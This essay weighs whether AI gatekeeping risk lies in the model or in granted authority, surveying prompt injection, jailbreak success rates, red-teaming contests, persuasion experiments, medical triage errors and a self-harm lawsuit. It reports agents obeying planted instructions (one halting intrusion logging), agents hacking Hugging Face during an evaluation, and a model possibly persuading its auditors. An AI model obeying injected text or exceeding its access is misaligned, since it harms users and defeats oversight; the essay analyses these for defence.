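# AI systems as gatekeepers: whether the danger lies in the model or in the authority it is given

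## Models, tools, authority and gatekeepers

A language model is a computer program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on such models. Hospitals, insurers, employers, banks and emergency services have begun to use them, alongside older kinds of artificial intelligence (AI), in work that determines who gets a prescription, a payment, a job, a loan or an ambulance. Some people who worry about this think the danger lies in the model itself, in what it can write and how easily a stranger can steer it, while others think it lies in the tools and decisions that organisations hand over to the model. Judging between these views requires tracing generated text from the program to the person it affects, and everyday phrases such as "the AI decided" leave out most of the steps in between.

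### From text to effect

A language model takes the text so far, calculates which token (a word or part of one) is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. This loop can produce a sonnet or a verdict on a mortgage application, but the model does nothing else by itself.

A model's text takes effect in one of three ways. A person may read it and act on it, as when a nurse looks up a dose and gives it. Software may execute it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that an application may turn a model's output into a command that runs without human supervision. Or an institution may treat the text as a decision, so that the word "denied" in a certain field of a claimant's file counts as the insurer's answer. Staff or software usually have to carry out an institutional decision too, but a rule of the organisation makes it binding. A clerk who pays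 a claim marked "denied" therefore breaks a rule, whereas the nurse can disbelieve what she reads without breaking any.

A *tool* is software that a model can use, such as a database, a browser or a payment system. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. An *agent* is a model that uses tools in a loop, so that its output leads to actions whose results shape its next output.

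*Authority* is the power an organisation gives a system's output to settle or shape what happens to someone. It is different from having tools. An agent that searches the web for cheap flights has tools but hardly any authority. A credit score printed on a sheet of paper can't operate anything, but it has authority if the bank refuses everyone below 600. When a system has both, an attacker may not need to break in anywhere, only to get the system to use the permissions it already has. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* quotes a researcher at Ox Security, a company that sells protection against such attacks: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

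A *gatekeeper* is a person or system that decides whether someone gets something they seek. Machines were used as gatekeepers before language models existed. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities* mentions hiring algorithms that filter applications and statistical models of reoffending that influence criminal sentences. The article relies on Yaron Singer, a Cisco executive who has built a business on guarding AI systems. These earlier programs each perform one predefined task. A spam filter, for example, can do nothing worse than put a message in the wrong folder. A language model can produce any text, so an organisation that wants only "approve" or "refuse" from it has to impose that limit from outside.

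Gatekeepers err by refusing someone who qualifies (a *false denial*) or admitting someone who does not (a *false approval*). The two errors usually harm different people. A false denial harms the applicant, who has good reason to complain. A false approval may harm the institution, a third party, or even the applicant, if they are approved for a drug that is unsafe for them. The person who could report a false approval is often the one who wanted it.

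Suppose the same model writes the false sentence "The applicant meets the requirements" in three offices. In the first, an employee who asked for a draft letter has the file open, sees the mistake and deletes the line. In the second, the model assesses 400 applications for one job, software sorts them by its assessments, and the recruiter reads the top twenty. The false sentence moves one candidate into that group and another down to twenty-first place, and neither will ever learn of it. In the third, a claims office, the sentence releases a payment within seconds, and getting the money back may take a lawsuit.

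A test of the model alone would give the same result for all three offices. The model still matters, because one that wrote the false sentence half as often would halve the damage in each office. But the amount of damage also depends on what each office has connected to the sentence.

### One stream of text

A model can make mistakes on its own, but someone can also cause them deliberately because of how the model receives its input. A developer who builds an application on a model writes instructions for it in plain language, called the system prompt. The application then adds the material to work on, such as an email, a medical history or a CV. The instructions and the data form one sequence of tokens and, as NIST points out, do not reach the model through separate channels.

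NIST likens prompt injection in language models to SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. Many websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the language of databases, so a visitor who typed a piece of SQL could make the database run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he argues that a model has no inner distinction between data and instructions for a fix to enforce, since there is "only ever 'next token'". In his view, training a model to prioritise its instructions, or marking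 off the data with labels, only adds a distinction on top of a technology that lacks one. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone can manipulate into using privileges that they themselves lack.

How blurred the line is can be measured. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, gave models a task and some data, and slipped in an unrelated question that has a one-word answer. A model might have to say whether a sentence about a product launch was positive or negative, while an extra line asked what one calls a group of crows. If the word "murder" turned up in the reply, the model had answered the question instead of classifying it. The researchers put each question once among the instructions, where the model ought to answer it, and once in the data,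 where it ought not to, and computed

separation score = questions answered in the instructions but not in the data ÷ questions answered in the instructions.

A model that always kept instructions and data apart would score 100 percent. With no special precautions, the nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent, and larger or newer models did no better than smaller or older ones in the same family. A carefully worded warning in the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8 to 95.3 percent, though it still answered hundreds of questions that it should have left alone. Further training raised the average score of seven smaller models to 95.5 percent, but they then answered only 50.0 percent of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8 percent. These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The paper is still useful for its definition and for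 an example in which nobody means any harm. A colleague's email about a team event asks the recipient to confirm receipt, and a model whose only task is to summarise the email sends the confirmation itself.

It remains unclear whether the fault is permanent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, states that prevention is impossible in the general case, though developers keep getting better at preventing specific cases. Zverev and colleagues write more cautiously that experiments can never prove that existing techniques must fail, and they hope new architectures will solve the problem. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts this by building the separation of instructions and data into the model, and it measures the result with the same score. Anyone deploying a model today would be prudent to assume that this separation can fail.

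A weakness that lets an input produce an output the operator did not intend is a *vulnerability*. One way to exploit it is *prompt injection*, text placed in material a model reads that changes the model's behaviour against the operator's wishes. Another is a *jailbreak*, a user's input that gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by writing something its developer trained it to refuse. NIST divides such attacks by who carries them out into direct attacks, in which the system's user types the manipulative text, and indirect attacks, in which a third party plants it in a document or web page that the system later takes in. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack. Indirect attacks seem harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found direct attacks succeeded against its model GPT-5.6 Sol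 about 0.05 percent of the time, compared with 3.77 percent for instructions hidden in content that an agent processed.

### The person judged writes the evidence

An AI gatekeeper assesses documents from people who gain from a favourable verdict, such as a candidate's CV, a borrower's loan form or a patient's description of symptoms. Most documents that a model summarises come from people with no interest in misleading it. David C's standard case is a recruitment system in which a candidate hides an instruction in the CV where a human reader will not see it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same case to distinguish the employer's trusted prompt from the candidate's untrusted text.

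The party an AI system screens may be an intruder rather than an applicant. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a Check Point engineer's account of a company, which he did not name, that had agents search its security logs for signs of intrusion. Such logs include free text supplied by visitors. Intruders used it to write an instruction to stop recording their traffic for a while, and the agent complied. This is a vendor's anecdote without details that anyone could check, but it resembles the CV case because the party under scrutiny wrote part of the evidence.

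Prompt injection is a separate problem from ordinary lying. A borrower who overstates his income deceives a human underwriter and a model alike, and the remedy in both cases is to ask the employer. Prompt injection manipulates how the model judges the application, so it can work even when every stated fact is true.

One defence is to clean the material before it reaches the model. Wang and colleagues trained a small second model to delete planted instructions, which cut the success rate of attacks from over 40 percent to about 2 percent with little loss of usefulness, though they concede that the most sophisticated attacks may still get through. David C takes a stricter rule from a discussion among developers, that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. This rule is sound for an assistant that sorts email, but a gatekeeper can hardly follow it.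 A gatekeeper for loans, for example, has to read applications from people who cannot approve their own loans, and then approve or refuse those loans.

### Expected harm

A simple product helps to compare one case with another:

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × harm per error × share of errors not caught.

In an example with invented figures, an office handles 50,000 claims a year with a model that gets 2 percent of them wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. If the model only drafts letters, staff may catch 95 percent of the errors, and the remaining 50 may cost £20 each to correct, or £1,000 a year. If the model releases payments, it still makes 1,000 errors, but staff may miss 60 percent of them at £800 each, which comes to £480,000 a year.

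The last term depends on what checks the model's verdicts. An *independent check* is a test of the verdict that does not rely on the model, such as a fixed list of permitted drugs. A human reviewer can serve as one, but less reliably than one might expect, because of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when their own judgment would have differed. False denials and false approvals differ in how much harm they do and how often they are discovered, so the formula should be applied to each separately and the results added. Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result if the most harmful errors are the most often missed.

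An average error rate is most misleading when someone picks inputs to cause errors, because it describes cases as they happen to come in. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 claimants learn of a text that wins approval half the time. They add 250 false approvals, and the office's error rate rises from 2 percent to about 2.5, a change that a manager could put down to chance. But while honest claims vary in size, these 500 claimants can all ask for the maximum. If that is £10,000, they can take £2.5 million, more than three times what all the errors on honest claims would cost if nobody caught any of them. Deliberate manipulation therefore needs a separate calculation that uses the attackers' success rate instead of the average error rate.

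That rate rises with repeated attempts. In the comparison that Schneier discusses, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with fifteen. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If attempts were independent, fifteen tries at 3.1 percent would succeed about 38 percent of the time. The actual rate is lower, presumably because a scenario that withstands one attack tends to withstand similar ones, but repetition still helps a great deal. The Decoder reported that in a test with very strong attacks, the success rate against an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 63 percent with a hundred.

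*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no hint of it, so contestants were trying to raise the share of errors that go uncaught. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so many people can use one discovery against many institutions. Contestants knew far more than a job applicant would know about an employer's software, because they saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of real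 incidents.

The setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. A later model in the same family did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of a little over 2 percent, which would matter to a gatekeeper handling 50,000 cases a year. The institution also controls how many attempts an attacker gets, and it sets no limit if its website lets people resubmit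 a refused form as often as they like.

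## The argument over where the danger lies

In March 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, now called AI as Normal Technology. They still list it among their foundational essays. They argued against the assumption that one can tell whether a model is safe by examining it by itself, which they thought was so widespread that people rarely stated it. Companies act on this assumption when they pay for *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model before release to find out what harmful things it will produce. Policymakers act on it when they look for a threshold of training computation above which a model counts as risky enough to regulate.

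### What the model cannot see

Their main example is phishing, email that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A model can write a persuasive message to a named employee about an urgent deadline and include a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model never receives that page. A marketing department might ask for much the same email, so a developer who wanted a model to refuse every request for a phishing email would have to make it refuse to write email.

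This reasoning applies however capable the model is. If two requests consist of the same text, the model cannot tell them apart, so it either helps both senders or refuses both. Better training cannot supply information that is missing from the input. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this problem with jailbreaks, which developers might one day fix.

They find the same pattern in disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading framing afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about fifty times the effect of false ones. Their third example, bioweapons, is weaker. They are right that most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology. But they also argue that the information is already online and that the hard part is the laboratory work.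 That argument depends on what the models of 2024 could add, and it would fail for a model that could coach a beginner through the laboratory work.

They allow a few exceptions. Some content is harmful whoever asks for it, such as child sexual abuse images, and a model ought to refuse to make it. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but dropped them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They added, however, that many developers sensibly block all nudes, while nobody could justify blocking all email.

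They therefore recommend placing defences against misuse mainly where attackers use the output, as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses already do for phishing. They want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what older models and ordinary software already allow. A collaboration they belonged to had found that openly released models added substantial marginal risk in intimate images but little in the automated search for software flaws, though those models were far weaker than the ones of 2026. They say red teamers should stop asking whether anyone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes, and instead give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead this work because, in their view, a developer would rather not learn that its model can run a hacking campaign it cannot prevent.

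AI gatekeeping differs from phishing in how much the user tells the model. A fraudster hides his purpose, whereas an insurer that screens claims with a model has every reason to supply the policy, the claim and the medical notes. If the model then refuses a valid claim, the cause may not be missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection, and they agree that studying the models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed ones for legal or medical advice.

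### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a much longer essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, extends this view. It answers the objection that one could give the model the missing context. To judge its users' intentions, a model would need extensive access to their personal information. That would violate a basic principle of computer security, that each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and it would give thieves more to steal.

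Narayanan and Kapoor extend the essay's argument from misuse to risk in general, which they think arises mainly when people deploy AI and much less when developers build it. They describe the catastrophe that others fear in two steps. Growing capability leads to growing power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and growing power leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop capability from leading to power, so they put their hopes in *alignment*, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep power away from the model, though they credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased output and hindering casual attackers.

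Their best evidence about gatekeepers is that many of the programs are crude. Their earlier research listed about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, including predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Few people would fear a regression equation on its own, but it can do harm when a court or an agency acts on it.

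Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of how authority will spread is less convincing. They expect AI systems to prove themselves where little is at stake before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. But the same essay describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from signs that treatment had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but the hospitals that used this one evidently adopted it too soon.

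In 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They argue that alignment alone cannot prevent such incidents and that known methods of control would have prevented this one, though they do not expect those methods to be enough as agents improve. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects their whole framework and holds that the urgency of proper governance and technical progress on alignment cannot be overstated.

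### When it makes sense to change the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to the original essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system around it or the setting where people use it. Choosing the right place takes skill, he wrote, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other do not help.

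To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can assess whether AI is safe, while O'Keefe asks where one can usefully act to make it safer. A tyre manufacturer cannot tell whether a particular driver will crash, but it can still prevent crashes by using better rubber. The disagreement is also narrower than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor expressly deny that aligning models is useless.

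The case of the nude images suggests a rule for deciding when a model should refuse a whole type of request. Let *p* be the share of such requests that come from people who mean harm, *H* the harm prevented by refusing one of them, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing an honest one. Refusing them all is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a fraudster who would use it to steal £500, and each honest email is worth £1 to its sender. Refusing all 10,000 would prevent £500 of theft but cost honest senders £9,999. If one request in a hundred came from a fraudster, the same refusal would prevent £50,000 of theft and cost honest senders £9,900. For abuse images of children, *p*, the probability that a request is harmful, is practically 1. *H* reflects marginal risk, the harm the model adds, so it is almost nothing if the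 fraudster can write the email himself.

A gatekeeper cannot avoid errors by refusing to answer, because for the applicant a refusal is already one of the errors. A more accurate model does help. The developer makes that improvement once, and it reaches every institution that uses the model, including those with no staff who could test it. Developers also work on both the model and the system around it. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained them to do it better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the session so that the user can review it.

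### Upstream and downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares traditional safety engineering (*downstream* safety), which dates from around 1950, with newer work on general-purpose models (*upstream* safety). Downstream safety assesses a product where people will use it. Upstream safety assesses a model largely apart from any particular use, by its capabilities, such as helping someone make a bioweapon or evading human control. In the paper's example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

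A downstream analysis either starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and works back to the faults that might cause it, or starts from a known fault and works forward. In one established method, the hazard and operability study, engineers are prompted with words such as "omission" (something that should have happened did not) and "commission" (something happened that should not have). In a claims office, a false denial would be an omission and a false approval would be a commission.

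The two traditions are also used to different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million operations, while some jailbreaks have reportedly succeeded tens of percent of the time in upstream tests. McDermid and colleagues decline to call the higher rate unacceptable, because whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

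Certifying a language model once for all uses would be hard, because even a car part can be difficult to analyse for every use, and a model has far more possible uses. A standard for cars permits engineers to analyse a part independently of the vehicle. One of the three authors advised on such an analysis of a flat electric motor and found it difficult. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design.

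Still, some faults are hard to see from any single place of use. Engineers call it a *common mode failure* when several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, so an office that uses one model to check another's verdicts may have a less independent check than it thinks. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's model may also face the same model at the next employer, and neither employer would notice, since each sees only its own applicants. McDermid and colleagues would leave particular uses to sector regulators and have national AI regulators handle risks that cut across sectors. They also hope that upstream tests will one day give downstream engineers a list of the ways a model tends to go wrong.

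### Hot dog or not hot dog

Jeffrey Snover, the software engineer who created Microsoft's PowerShell, takes a more extreme position than any of these writers. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error* he argues that calling a model safe or unsafe is like calling the number seven heavy: "Systems can be safe or unsafe. Components cannot." A hard disk that holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records is part of an unsafe system, but the same disk may do no harm in a system that keeps copies in three distant data centres.

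Snover illustrates this with an app from the television comedy *Silicon Valley* that labels things as either "hot dog" or "not hot dog". Mistaking a bratwurst for a hot dog harms no one. However clever the model is, the surrounding software lets through only one of those two verdicts, so a fear that it might escape or take over is misplaced. The system becomes dangerous when he moves the same model, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training), to a rural emergency room, where it recommends diagnoses without a doctor's oversight.

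However, this move both gives the model authority over patients and widens its output from two labels to any diagnosis it can put into words, so it leaves open whether the narrow output was what made the app safe. If the two labels were instead replaced with "pay" and "deny", each verdict would still carry only one bit of information, but a patient whose valid claim for an operation was wrongly denied might have to find the money herself or go without.

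Restricting a model's output to "pay" or "deny" prevents some harms, such as sending a patient's medical file to a stranger or inventing a new payee. But it offers little protection against a dishonest claimant, who only needs to turn a "deny" into a "pay". The restriction does not prevent unfairness either. A system can wrongly deny one group's claims twice as often as another's using only permitted outputs, and no single verdict would reveal the disparity.

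Snover wrote the piece after an MIT workshop on a safety design method that begins by defining the system, its goals and its losses. A loss is anything that would upset a stakeholder. The list of losses is short for the hot dog app, but for insurance claims it depends on who counts as a stakeholder. An insurer that listed only overpayments could make its system look safer by denying more claims.

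Snover's comparison with numbers goes too far. The number seven has no weight, but a disk has a failure rate, and a buyer who prefers the disk with the lower rate is not making a category error. Snover himself advises engineers to begin by understanding the flaws of their components, and he complains that AI comes without a specification sheet like a disk's. Once someone has measured a model's flaws, it matters little whether they call the result safety. The meaning of the word is unsettled anyway. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), no consensus has emerged even on what makes a research topic part of the field.

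### Two swaps

Calculating the harm after changing either the model or its authority, while keeping the other fixed, shows how the two combine. In the invented claims office, expected harm can be split into the model's error rate and the remaining terms of the formula. The remaining terms roughly measure authority, because they give the cost if every verdict were wrong. That cost is £50,000 when the model only drafts letters that staff check, and £24 million when the model releases payments.

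| Expected harm per year | Model wrong in 2% of claims | Model wrong in 1% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts letters | £1,000 | £500 |
| Model releases payments | £480,000 | £240,000 |

Changing the model halves the harm in both rows, and changing the authority multiplies it by 480 in both columns, so the two factors multiply. A better model therefore saves the most where the authority is greatest. It saves £500 in one office and £240,000 in the other, whereas it would save the same amount in both if the two contributions were added.

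Suppose an office moves from the safest cell of the table to the most dangerous one by adopting the worse model and letting it release payments. Annual harm rises by £479,500. If the office changes the model first, that step adds £500 and the new authority adds £479,000, so the model seems responsible for about 0.1% of the increase. If it grants the authority first, that step adds £239,500 and the worse model adds £240,000, or about half. The model's share depends on the order of the changes because the effects of model and authority multiply, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the danger lies in the model.

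The effect of a particular change can still be attributed to the model or the system. If a supplier updates its model overnight and the error rate triples while the office carries on as before, the increase is due to the model. If the office stops checking letters and lets the same model pay claims, the increase is due to the system. "Mainly the model" and "mainly the system" are both defensible answers to different questions, and people who state either as a general truth usually have a particular change in mind. The factor of 480 comes from invented figures. A real change of model can also matter a great deal, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in resisting prompt injection suggests.

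In practice the two factors are hard to vary separately. A model's error rate depends partly on the setting, as hospitals found with the sepsis tool. The risk from a system's authority also depends on how its permissions combine. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *Nervous About ChatGPT?*, warned that combining tools for looking things up with tools for sending messages or operating machines amplifies the risks of each. They imagined a model that finds a person's phone number, records their voice, impersonates them to their bank to reset the password and empties the account, using a simple tool for each step.

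People also tend to give a model more authority as it improves. An office whose model errs in 2 percent of claims may use it only to draft letters, where the expected harm from its errors is £1,000 a year. When a new version errs in only 1 percent, the manager may trust it to release payments, and the expected harm rises to £240,000. The office may still gain if it saves more than that in wages, but the claimants, who bear some of the harm, do not share in the savings.

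The product is also zero when a system has no authority, which implies that such a system does no harm. That holds only if people act on what a model writes only when an organisation has told them to, and if agents use only the access that someone meant to give them. There is evidence against both assumptions.

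## Harm done without any granted authority

People don't have to take a chatbot's advice, and nobody has given the chatbot power over those who do. If the advice harms them, whether this is evidence against the claim that models are dangerous only through what people hand over to them depends on what handing over includes. If it includes giving the model a reader, no case could ever count against the claim, because all harmful text has a reader. The claim becomes testable if it covers only things the model controls in the way it controls a payment system that carries out any valid request. Readers are not controlled in this sense, because they can doubt what they read, ask someone else or do nothing. How far that freedom protects them depends on who they are and what they want from the model.

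### Coaching a beginner

Perhaps the most feared harm from text alone is that a model might help an amateur make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the laboratory work is the hard part, but their argument holds only as long as a model cannot teach that work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can teach it.

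They recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants had to complete five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being shown how. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

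The main outcome was success in all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with models succeeded in all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. The models do seem to have helped with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55.3 percent succeeded. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group had reached that step. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though anything from 0.74 to 2.6 times was plausible.

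The same models had scored well on written biology tests, but in the laboratory they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group became more convinced that they were missing something. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

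The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish, but so few did that, by their own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. However, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the makers of the models, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

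Whatever the size of the effect, the beginner chooses the goal and does the work, and the model does not control him. He relies on it much as he might rely on a textbook. Nobody granted the model any authority that could be withdrawn, so the remaining places to intervene are the model's own refusals, the classifiers around it and the sale of laboratory materials.

### Changing minds

The beginner in the laboratory already knows what he wants, whereas a model used for persuasion is meant to change what a person wants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

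In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who tried to win them over, and rated it again. Most of the human persuaders could win £1,000 for being the best in their group. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The table shows the average shift in opinion, in percentage points, compared with people who had only chatted about something non-political.

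| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved a little, though this could have been due to chance.

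The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI replied in under a second with 294. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims moved opinions further, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell them apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. An operator could build the same limit into a chat application without changing the model.

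In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The model did not control any of these donors. Fewer than half (48 percent) of the people who opposed a policy before talking to an AI supported it afterwards. But an organisation that runs thousands of conversations can rely on the average effect without controlling any particular person. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted about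 policy for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI system with aims of its own could persuade the people whose job is to audit it. This possibility matters more for gatekeepers than elections do, but they did not test it. If it happened, a model would not need any authority of its own, because it could use someone else's. For example, a model with no access to a payment system could still cause a payment by convincing a clerk who may release it.

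### Whether to go to hospital

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives people health guidance, including advice on how urgently to see a doctor. In February Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of that advice in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the test as the first independent safety evaluation of the service.

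Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, presenting each under 16 conditions for a total of 960 answers. Three physicians independently judged how urgent the cases were. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases, but treated 52 percent of true emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

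Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports, for example, that the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and for impending respiratory failure, when both required a visit to an emergency department. In the same article, Ramaswamy says the service handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but struggled where the danger is less obvious. NDTV (2026) adds that alerts meant for suicidal users appeared inconsistently.

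These are the two errors a gatekeeper can make, although the service has no power to grant or refuse care. Advice to wait works like a false denial, and an unnecessary trip to hospital resembles a false approval, which also burdens staff and other patients. Both errors do harm only if the patient follows the advice. A patient who feels worse can ignore it and call an ambulance, so the model does not control her. A caller has no such option once an ambulance service's software has ranked her call as minor. But people ask such questions because they cannot judge the danger themselves, and the service did worst in the cases where a layperson would find it hardest to notice a mistake.

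The percentages describe answers to written cases, so they don't show how many real patients would have stayed at home, or whether a search engine or a worried relative would have advised them better. Still, around 40 million US adults use the service for health advice each day, according to OpenAI figures cited by Digital Health. OpenAI gave the model no power over these people, but it invited them to rely on the model by launching a product for health guidance. That was a decision about deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite it in support of their view.

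### A lawsuit over a chatbot and self-harm

Courts are now being asked how far a chatbot can be responsible when a user harms himself. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from the people close to him. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* says they argue that the product's design was defective and not reasonably safe for ordinary consumers or minors. The Center, which advised the parents' lawyers, also writes that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold without ChatGPT ending the conversation.

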